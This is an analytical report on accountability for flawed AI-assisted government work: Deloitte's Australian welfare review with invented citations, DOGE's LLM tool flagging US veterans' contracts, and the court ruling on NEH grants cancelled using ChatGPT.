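Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to show that they are looking for work, for example by attending appointments. If they don't, the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of rules and software introduced in 2018, can suspend, cut or cancel their payments. The software makes automated decisions using fixed rules, not AI. If a father misses an appointment because his child is ill, the software can suspend his payment before any official hears why.

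By late 2024, critics were accusing the government of cancelling payments illegally. Deloitte's main task was to check whether the rules in the code had a clear basis in law and policy, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. This was a sensible question after Robodebt. Newsday reported that the fee was A$440,000.

According to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement by the welfare advocacy group ACOSS, Deloitte could not give its client assurance that the framework operated lawfully, and it found that the system applied penalties automatically "without sufficient safeguards". In a separate investigation, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that two agencies had not acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel people's payments.

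### What the department checked

On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues". Nine items were about broken web links and three about page numbers. Emails the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom-of-information law show no other check of the references before it accepted the report. The invented books and articles had no web links, so a check for broken links could not detect them.

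The department told the news site Region that it published the review on 14 August, although several news reports say July, the date on the report itself. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the review credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of. He concluded that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. Rudge alerted journalists, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked the department and Deloitte about four of the sources.

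Deloitte replied to the department that same day, saying the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper found an error in the main text. The report attributed two quoted paragraphs to a judge's orders in the case of Deanna Amato, who had challenged a Robodebt demand. The quoted words did not appear in the orders, which had no paragraphs with the numbers cited. The report also misspelt the judge's name and gave the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

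By then the department was also checking references. Its staff went through the final report's 141 footnotes and could not find about a dozen of the works as cited. Some of these works were cited repeatedly, so they accounted for roughly one footnote in five. An official who looked up ten footnotes at random in July would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one that cited such a work.

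Even the full check had limits. It marked the same wrong report number as an error in three footnotes and as accurate in two others. It recorded whether each cited work existed and whether its details were right, but not whether the work supported the sentence that cited it.

### The AI use that Deloitte disclosed

Deloitte had used AI in two ways, which press reports tended to treat as one. It explained both on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the panel of approved consultancies.

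The employment department had agreed to the first use, in which Deloitte's team analysed the framework's computer code with ChatGPT-based tools running on the department's own cloud system.

The second use came at the end of the job, when the team had ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house assistant shorten a summary of the Amato case. They also gave the AI a source list and some draft citations to complete and format. This risked hallucinations, because the AI could fill any gap in a footnote with an invented title or page range.

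Deloitte told Finance that the employment department already knew what had caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible for the review, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte had "at no point" told the department that generative AI was the cause, and she asked the firm to correct its statement to Finance. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

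Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, and the department posted it a week later. The methodology section now disclosed a tool chain based on the model GPT-4o. An academic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper story, called this a confession that AI had done the core analysis. But the department had approved that tool chain for examining the code. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte did not mention any new disclosure about the citations, so a reader of the corrected report could easily have blamed the approved use of AI rather than the one at fault.

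On 14 October the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the department. Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) admits that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This appears to contradict what the firm had told Finance six weeks earlier, that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with its policies but missed some errors.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

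### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte has consistently said that the errors did not affect its findings. This is most believable for the findings about the software, which came from the software's code, internal documents and interviews. Removing a footnote's citation of an invented law book does not change whether the code contains a rule with no basis in law. The Ombudsman's conclusion also makes it more likely that the system had serious faults, although the Ombudsman investigated cancelled payments rather than all of the code.

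However, outsiders cannot check much of this evidence, because the interview records and many of the documents are not public. There is also some doubt about the AI analysis of the code. In a letter to Finance, Deloitte said that staff reviewed the output of both the code tools and the in-house assistant, correcting some errors and missing others. It did not say there whether any of the missed errors were in the code analysis. A programmer and a lawyer could test the analysis by tracing a random sample of the coded rules to the law by hand. Neither Deloitte nor the department has published such a test.

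The claim is weaker for the legal and academic arguments, as Deloitte's own list of corrections shows. The final report had cited an invented book attributed to Crawford six times, each with a different page range. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter of a real book, without page numbers. It also replaced an invented article on social security attributed to Carolyn Adams with her real article on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office.

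Someone who has read a source and mistyped its title can normally correct the title and keep the page number. Deloitte used an article about the information commissioner as a replacement, which seems weak support for a report on welfare penalties. This suggests that someone may have looked for support after the claim was already written, though it is possible that the AI garbled genuine entries in Deloitte's source list, as the firm's explanation implies.

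In another case, Deloitte cited a real article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, but under the wrong title, to support building the software from flexible modules. The newspaper objected that Carney's article argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and argued that modular software would make it easier to bring in human review and handle complex cases. That is a reasonable argument about software design, but it is Deloitte's own, and citing Carney gave it an authority that his article did not obviously provide.

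The false quotation had a similar effect. It attributed to the judge the principle that the burden is on the decision-maker to be satisfied, on the evidence, that a person owes a debt. The principle is sound, and the recommendations may well be the same without the quotation. But a department will give the principle more weight if it believes that a federal judge stated it in those words.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied the report, originally listed a literature review among the firm's methods and cited the invented book there. The false sources matter if the literature helped shape the findings. If the findings are all the same without them, the literature review contributed little, and the department paid for footnotes that made the report look better supported than it was. The academic who said that nobody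 could trust the recommendations had a good case about those based on scholarship, but he went too far about those based on the code.

### Who answers, and what the refund bought

Deloitte was accountable mainly to its client. Rishniw demanded that it repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax, on the grounds that the instalment was meant to pay for a report that met professional standards, and Deloitte agreed. The department declined to tell journalists the amount, which became public only through a freedom-of-information release.

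The refund was about 22% of the price. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought Deloitte should return the full amount. A partial refund is defensible because much of the fee paid for months of work on the code, and the department was still using the results. Holding back a final payment until the work is finished also gives an agency some leverage, and Finance recommends paying in stages. But the refund probably hurt Deloitte less than the bad publicity did, and it did not establish which findings were sound or help jobseekers.

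As a stronger sanction, Finance can suspend a firm from the panel, which prevents agencies from giving the firm new work through the panel. It suspended another firm, McNair yellowSquares, in August 2024, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). In the released letters, Finance considered whether the Deloitte errors were a "significant event" under the panel agreement. Deloitte argued that they weren't, and the letters do not record a decision.

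The officials who accepted the report are responsible for that decision. Rishniw's letters treat the department as a client let down by its supplier, which was true, but the department had also published the report under its own name on its website. A minister who acts on such a report has to answer to parliament for doing so. Ministers cannot be expected to check 141 footnotes, so they depend on officials to test the work, and the officials here had depended on Deloitte.

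Jobseekers are in the weakest position. Deloitte states that it accepts no duty of care to anyone except the government. A jobseeker who lost payments because the department followed bad advice would probably have to challenge the department's decision, and might never learn that a consultant's report had influenced it.

### New contract terms

The federal government has since changed its terms for consultants. The Department of Finance told firms by email that agencies asking for quotes would now state whether they allow AI. If they do, the firm must say which systems it plans to use, how it will use them and how it will handle data. The contract then requires the firm to use only systems the agency has approved, check their output and keep detailed records. The government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, according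 to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

Under these terms, using an unapproved chatbot to complete citations would be a breach of contract, and an agency could ask for the records to see what had happened. This is an improvement, but a separate set of optional federal clauses has a gap that would have mattered in this case. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a law firm's guide, notes that a supplier must provide records only while it is using AI on the job, unless the agency asks for more. Questions about Deloitte's report began seven weeks after it was finished.

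The new terms also leave most of the checking to the firm. Deloitte had already trained its staff to compare AI output with the original sources, and they still missed the invented books. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), issued in July, lists six responsibilities for agencies, such as managing conflicts of interest and reporting unresolved problems, but checking a report's sources before paying for it is not one of them. The guide also states that excluding AI could make the work slower and more expensive.

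### Newfoundland and Western Australia

In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with a shortage of health workers. The Independent revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that do not exist. Deloitte accepted that the citations were wrong but stood by its recommendations. The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident complained. Brake (2026) reported in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the regulator later said it could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that had produced the plan.

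Rishniw had refused to approve Deloitte's draft press statement about the Australian report. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that in Newfoundland, internal emails showed Deloitte helped write the government's response to the story. The province has since given itself the power to approve, refuse or audit a supplier's use of AI.

Western Australia's state government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. This time the report disclosed that the firm had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Readers still found invented references in October 2026, and journalists then found wrong totals in an appendix. It gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The state wants its money back,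 although it says it was told that the errors do not change the findings.

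## The tool a short-term employee built to cut US veterans' contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, worked for less than two months in 2025 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. He was unpaid, so the VA could not ask for a refund as Deloitte's clients could. He built an AI tool that labelled contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them.

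Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which placed small teams in federal agencies to cut spending, contracts and staff. President Trump created DOGE by executive order in January 2025, and Elon Musk ran it for its first months.

Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom that obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source. Lavingia also published a version of the code and described the job in a blog post, *DOGE Days*.

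### How the tool read a contract

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA had about 76,000 contracts by its own count and more than 90,000 by Lavingia's. Staff were checking them by hand, which meant finding each contract, contacting the person responsible and working out whether the department needed the service. Lavingia started on 17 March. He had no experience of government or health care and no formal training in AI. He finished the first version of his tool on 18 March, using AI to help write the code.

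The program sent the beginning of each contract to an OpenAI language model, along with written instructions (a prompt). In the first of two passes, the model extracted facts such as the contract number and value. In the second, it classified the contract as munchable or not. Lavingia then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, a few pages that often contain little more than summary information. OpenAI already sold models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older one that VA had under contract.

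For one contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still labelled the contract munchable, on the grounds that there was no evidence of clinical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. The program treated missing information as a reason to cancel, whereas a more cautious one would have set the document aside for a person to read.

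In the first pass, the model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these errors hallucinations, but in some cases the model had copied a real number that was out of date or referred to something else. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed more than a thousand identical figures. Lavingia could also have looked up the correct values in USASpending, a public database, without using AI. He acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

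GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) explains that Lavingia's prompt for the second pass sorted contracts by their distance from patients. Direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, was level 0 and safe. Level 1 covered necessary consultants whose work VA could not do itself. Services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, and so were diversity programmes. The prompt did not define what made a consultant necessary, which benefits were "core" or what counted as a diversity programme. Lavingia also had the model judge whether prices were reasonable, without giving it any prices to compare.

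The instructions could also conflict. According to the text reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the prompt included an instruction to spare computer infrastructure that directly supported patient care. The model still flagged several contracts for internet service as too remote from patients. A hospital needs an internet connection to work, but the connection doesn't itself treat patients, so the instructions could have supported either answer.

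In about a third of cases, one of the model's reasons was that VA staff could do the work themselves. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, pointed out that this judgement requires detailed knowledge of medicine, management and the available staff. The model had none of this information. VA also had a hiring freeze, as Lavingia acknowledged, so it could not recruit people to take over the work.

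Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt, but ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that one passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough". Correcting only the missed cuts makes the list longer without necessarily making it more accurate. A basic test would have had contracting officers classify a couple of hundred contracts without seeing the model's answers, then counted both the contracts the model wrongly flagged and those it missed. Neither ProPublica nor Lavingia describes such a test.

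### Which contracts the department cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of these. Its reporters checked public contracting websites and tried to speak to people who knew the work. The cancelled work included blood analysis for a VA study and maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

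The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims* attributed hundreds of cancellations to the AI tool, a link ProPublica had not shown. VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, so his tool cannot have selected them.

The two dozen matches are weak evidence that the tool caused those cancellations. Democratic staff on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica. If VA had picked 655 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 17 would have been on a list of 2,000. The two dozen is a minimum, so the real overlap may be much larger. Establishing the link would require the date of each cancellation and the reviewer's reasons for it.

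Nor is it easy to say how many contracts VA cancelled for any reason.

| Who counted | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| VA, 3 March 2025 | 585 | Contracts it planned to cancel |
| VA, 16 May 2025 | More than 445 | Contracts "terminated and closed" |
| Democratic Senate staff, June 2025 | 655 | Cancellations they found, mainly in public databases |
| VA, July 2025 | 1,667 | Contracts it had terminated or was terminating |
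| VA's inspector general, September 2026 | 435 | Terminated contract actions, out of 2,210 reviewed |

VA gave a reasonable explanation for the difference between its first two figures. Its spokesman said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that winding down a contract can take months, so completed terminations lagged behind the announcements. The figures also differ in what they count. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) explains that a contract can include several separate orders, which the inspector general counted individually.

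The July figure was wrong. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), the inspector general found only 366 real terminations on that list. Most of the remaining 1,300 entries were supply orders that had ended normally, including orders for artificial limbs and wheelchair ramps. A VA official told the auditors that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

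VA had also told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when its value was about $74 million. The contracts VA terminated were worth about $1.1 billion in total, not the $120.9 billion it first reported, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. The inspector general blamed the misreporting on a faulty tracking dashboard and officials who did not understand contracting terms. Lavingia's tool had also inflated contract values, but nobody has shown that these reports included its errors.

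DOGE's savings claims for the whole government have similar problems. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (August 2026) found that some of the estimates behind a claimed $110 billion in savings were incorrect or lacked supporting evidence.

### Whether staff reviewed the list

Lavingia's main defence is that the tool did not cancel anything. He told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review" and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that career experts, contracting officials and senior staff had reviewed each decision, and called the wider exercise a "commonsense precedent".

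Even a crude list does limited harm if reviewers read every flagged contract properly, because a false flag mostly wastes their time. The evidence on how VA reviewed contracts is not reassuring, but nearly all of it predates the tool. On 21 February 2025, officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions and had 11 hours to review them, clear them with senior managers and report back. Some offices did not finish, and one director told the inspector general that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed anyway. Staff had also been told to justify keeping a contract in no more than 255 characters, or about two sentences.

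VA had a sensible questionnaire for these reviews, but officials had too little time to use it. It asked, for example, whether a contract provided care directly or required skills the department could not hire. In a letter to the department published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, senators said VA had admitted that it initially disregarded its experts' feedback.

Reviewers saved some contracts. The other 1,775 contract actions that the inspector general examined were either reinstated or never terminated for convenience (ended because the government considered that to be in its interest). Some may have been candidates for termination that officials decided to keep, though the supply orders on the July list show that others were not. Heckman (2026) reported in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the inspector general also found VA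 had generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. Those rules cover matters such as settling with the supplier, so a contracting officer can follow them and still end a contract that a hospital needs.

None of this shows how carefully anyone reviewed Lavingia's list in particular. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

### What the senators could not establish

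Members of Congress began asking about DOGE's work at VA on 12 February 2025 and said they had received "no substantive response" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs Democrats, *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*). Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, then wrote to VA's acting inspector general on 13 June. Their letter sets out what they had learned without the department's help (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025).

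The senators' staff had used public databases, internal documents and interviews to establish that VA had ended more than 650 contracts. Most appeared to support veterans directly or to support critical operations, including more than 15 for nursing home care. This was a preliminary judgement by the department's political opponents, but it rested on federal records, and VA had offered no complete list to contradict it. VA insisted that the cancellations would not harm veterans, but the senators said it had given them no evidence for this, no briefing and no explanation of its method.

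They asked the inspector general to find out what instructions Lavingia had received, who had approved his code, what had happened to each contract he identified and whether the use of AI had broken any rule. The inspector general's report, published 15 months later, corrected the number and value of the terminations but made no recommendations. Bureaucracy Times describes the report at length without mentioning the AI tool. The report's total of 2,210 contract actions is close to the roughly 2,000 contracts that the tool flagged, but no published account connects the two lists.

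Unusually, Lavingia put a version of the code on his public GitHub page in late March, with Musk's approval. Contractors contacted him to learn how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. In Bovens's terms, this was transparency without much accountability, because contractors could read the prompt but had to message its author privately to find out what it meant for a particular contract.

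### The law on temporary staff

Lavingia left the "employee/contractor/volunteer" field on his forms blank because he did not know which he was. His title was senior adviser to VA's chief of staff, and he received no salary. Different rules apply to different kinds of temporary staff, but his blog post does not give his legal category.

Some rules apply to all federal employees, no matter how briefly they serve. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars them from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their business. Employees who use a private messaging account for official business must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days.

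| Kind of staff | Financial disclosure | Outside pay for their government work | Who answers after they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employees, expected to serve up to 130 days a year | Usually confidential | Allowed | The agency that appointed them |
| Political appointees, whom an administration chooses and can usually dismiss | Usually public | Generally banned if the government pays them | The agency and its head |
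| Officials on loan ("detail") from another agency | Depends on their permanent job | Generally banned | The host agency for the work, though the home agency can still discipline them |
| People on leave from companies | Depends on the type of federal appointment | Depends on the appointment. Some exchange schemes allow it | The agency that used their work |

Musk and his deputy Steve Davis were special government employees, according to WIRED. The 130-day limit for such employees applies to days worked, so someone who works two days a week can stay all year. These employees usually disclose their finances confidentially, so outsiders cannot easily check them for conflicts of interest and have to rely on the agency's ethics lawyers.

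People on leave from companies raise the most obvious conflicts. If an engineer has arranged to return to a cloud-computing firm, Section 208 treats the firm's financial interests like her own, so she would have to stay out of a decision on that firm's contract. But if she wrote a prompt to screen all 76,000 contracts, including those of her firm and its competitors, she could argue that the prompt was broad policy and that the law covers only "particular" matters. An agency could avoid this argument by having someone else write the criteria. Nothing published suggests that Lavingia had a conflict of this kind.

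When one person holds several government appointments at once, it is harder to tell who is in charge. When the DOGE engineer Gavin Kliger arrived at the tax authority in February 2025, he already held two job titles at the government's personnel office, among other posts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he put five government laptops on a conference table and asked for a sixth.

Record-keeping depends heavily on people following the rules while they are still in the job. Lavingia told WIRED that Davis generally corresponded with DOGE staff through Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Experts and lawmakers had warned that using Signal for official business could break the law. An investigator trying to reconstruct how a contract got on the munchable list would need those conversations and the version of the prompt used that day.

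Once temporary employees leave, their agency remains responsible for its decisions but can no longer discipline them or order them to explain their work. They can still face prosecution for crimes they committed in the job, and the law limits how they may lobby their former colleagues. But inspectors general and minority-party members of Congress often cannot make them answer questions about a tool. Courts can obtain evidence if someone sues, as happened after DOGE staff used ChatGPT to choose humanities grants to cancel.

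Lavingia voluntarily answered questions from ProPublica's reporters. He spoke off the record while at DOGE, and on the record only after he lost his job in May for giving an interview to *Fast Company* magazine. The fullest public explanation of the tool therefore came from someone who no longer had authority over it.

### Whether short-term staff are worth having

Governments have good reasons to bring in short-term employees like Lavingia. They need programmers, and many who would not want a career in the civil service might work there for a few months. An outsider may also question spending that permanent staff have stopped noticing. Within eight weeks, Lavingia built the contracts tool, modernised VA's internal chatbot and built a chart of its nearly half a million employees. His blog post reproduces a claim that VA had been paying about $380,000 a month for minor website changes that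 one of its own engineers was now making in ten hours a week. If that is accurate, technical skill inside government can save a lot of money, though that engineer may not have been a temporary employee.

Speed is less valuable when the newcomer does not yet understand the organisation. On his third day, Lavingia was surprised to learn that federal layoff rules favour long service over performance. By then he had written a program to judge which contracts a health system needed. DOGE gave him little help, because it had no shared guide for its engineers and each one seemed to start from scratch. POGO's *VA’s DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* argued that nobody could reasonably use keyword searches to decide within weeks which contracts to end. The report also listed temporary employees' access to sensitive data among the changes that had alarmed federal workers.

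A permanent employee might have built an equally bad tool under the same 30-day deadline. The VA was already rushing its reviews in February, before Lavingia arrived, and he told ProPublica that 90,000 contracts were too many to review in that time, even with code. His short service probably did more damage after the tool was built, because he left before anyone could show him which of its flags were wrong.

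Nearly two dozen people whom DOGE hired or vetted were still in government in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kliger had become the Pentagon's chief data officer. Jeremy Lewin, who oversaw much of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, was directing foreign assistance at the State Department. An employee of the tax authority told Fortune (2025) that DOGE "became a shell company" as its people took on roles in individual agencies. Those who stay are easier to question about their earlier work, but they also gain more power over the agencies they came to cut.

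Thompson's idea of naming an overseer in advance would help when employees leave. A permanent official would approve each tool before use, keep the code, prompts and results, and have the authority to switch it off. This would take up the time of technical staff, who are already in short supply at agencies, and it would have slowed Lavingia down. But the senators could have asked that official about the version of the tool that Lavingia says he installed on VA's cloud system. After he left, VA declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

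## The US court ruling on humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The senators who asked who had approved Lavingia's code never got a public answer, but scholars who lost grants from another agency learned much more by suing. In April 2025, two DOGE employees ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. One of the employees had used ChatGPT to help choose the grants. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon in New York ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to make them. The government has appealed.

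### How NEH normally chose grants

NEH pays for research, books, archives and exhibitions in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Normally a panel of experts reads each application and NEH's staff make a recommendation. The application then goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of NEH's chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the humanities. With narrow exceptions, the law forbids the chair to approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs accepted these recommendations more than 90% of the time.

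NEH rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancellations in his about two decades there, and in the examples he remembered, the recipients had broken the terms of the grant.

### Ratings, keywords and a one-line prompt

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each award from a four-year period high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to these subjects. They recorded the ratings in a spreadsheet, but their review did not lead to any cancellations.

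On 12 March two members of DOGE's team for small agencies, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience running grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. The "Craziest Grants" included one for a virtual-reality project about Native American sites in the Southwest.

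Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had rated "not applicable". The American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued, says in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* that he submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, in under 120 characters.

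He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT received only the short description in the spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications either.

Most work in the humanities concerns some group's history, language or beliefs, so it is nearly always possible to find some link to diversity. NEH's staff could give a project that mentioned diversity in passing a low rating for its connection to the subject. ChatGPT had to answer yes or no to whether a project related to diversity "at all", so a passing mention was enough for a yes.

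### Plastics and whales

One of the grants was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic". It described how people in the plastics industry persuaded or pressured city officials between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite building codes and waste rules. ChatGPT answered yes. It explained that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes, and added the tag "#DEI".

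The explanation is a fair summary of the project, so it was not a hallucination in the usual sense, but it has nothing to do with DEI. The answer was also about 175 characters long, although Fox had set a limit of 120. It began with "This description", a phrase Fox had banned in the fuller version of the prompt given by the American Historical Association. Anyone who read the answer could have seen that ChatGPT was not following its instructions.

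A whaling museum had a grant for exhibits in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. The museum described the planned experience as "visitor-responsive, inclusive, inquiry-based". ChatGPT classified the project as DEI on the grounds that an inclusive experience "is aligned with DEI principles". The museum did use the word "inclusive", but it presumably meant that its exhibits would suit all kinds of visitors.

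McMahon lists many more mistakes, including ones involving grants to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts and to publish the surviving laws of ancient Rome. These are striking examples from a list of more than a thousand grants, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. That would require a blind test by NEH's staff, like the one VA's contracting officers could have run on Lavingia's tool.

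### Who made the decision

Michael McDonald, NEH's top lawyer, became its acting chair on the day of the first DOGE meeting, after the previous chair left at Trump's direction. Fox sent him lists that combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers, which appeared in a column headed "DEI Rationale". McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had produced them, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he disagreed with several, including one that described a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

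On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

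Fox sent the cancellation letters from an address outside NEH. The letters ended with McDonald's typed signature. He said he had not typed it, but he had allowed DOGE to use his name. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon rejected this because McDonald had told DOGE in writing that the decision was theirs, and he could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep and others were not. She ruled without a trial, which a judge may do only when no important fact is genuinely in dispute. Judges at this stage are not supposed to weigh one witness against another, so the government may well object on appeal that she should not have dismissed McDonald's sworn testimony. She reasoned that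 the emails contradicted it too clearly for a trial to be necessary.

### Whether the case was in the right court

Before ruling on the scholars' claims, McMahon had to decide whether she could hear the case. Under the Tucker Act, people seeking money from the government under a contract generally have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The government argued that a grant is in substance a contract, so the scholars should have sued there. McMahon disagreed, saying that their claims rested on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, not on the terms of their grants. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear such claims or order an agency to undo a decision, so sending the scholars there would have left them without a court to hear their case.

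The government's best argument on appeal is probably that the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that pushed disputes about cancelled grants towards that court. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote in one of them, thought that an ordinary federal court could probably review an agency's internal guidance but not the cancellations that followed from it. Judge McMahon read both orders narrowly because the Supreme Court had issued them without full argument and they dealt with different kinds of legal claim.

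### Three legal grounds and the part AI played in each

An official acts **ultra vires** by doing something the law gives them no power to do. Congress gave the power over NEH's grants to its chair, and no statute gives DOGE any power over them. Trump's orders told DOGE's teams to "advise" the heads of agencies, and in another case the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". The judge found that Fox and Cavanaugh had nevertheless chosen which grants to cancel, overruled the chair and sent the cancellation letters.

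The use of ChatGPT mattered least to this ground. Fox had devised the method, which helped to show who was in control, but DOGE would have had no more authority if he had carefully read every application himself. This ground would have been much weaker if McDonald had chosen to use ChatGPT and had made up his own mind about the answers.

**Free speech.** The government can promote its own opinions, and Congress can decline to fund an activity. But when the government sets up a programme to support private speech, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the speaker's viewpoint. McMahon held that NEH's grants support private speech. Authors can keep the copyright in their work, and NEH's terms include a disclaimer that the views expressed may not be its own. She also held that DEI is a viewpoint and that DOGE had cancelled grants because of it. Cavanaugh had testified that a grant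 related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep.

ChatGPT picked out the projects and supplied written reasons, which became evidence of why the grants ended. Whether those reasons were sound did not matter legally, because the judge looked at the viewpoint DOGE believed a project expressed. The whaling museum therefore had the same protection as a scholar who really was writing in favour of DEI. A more accurate AI system would not have made the cancellations lawful, because it would only have been better at finding the views DOGE wanted to stop funding.

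Other judges may not accept that cutting DEI grants discriminates against a viewpoint. In November 2026, judges on a federal appeals court in Chicago appeared sceptical of that argument in a dispute about education grants, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*.

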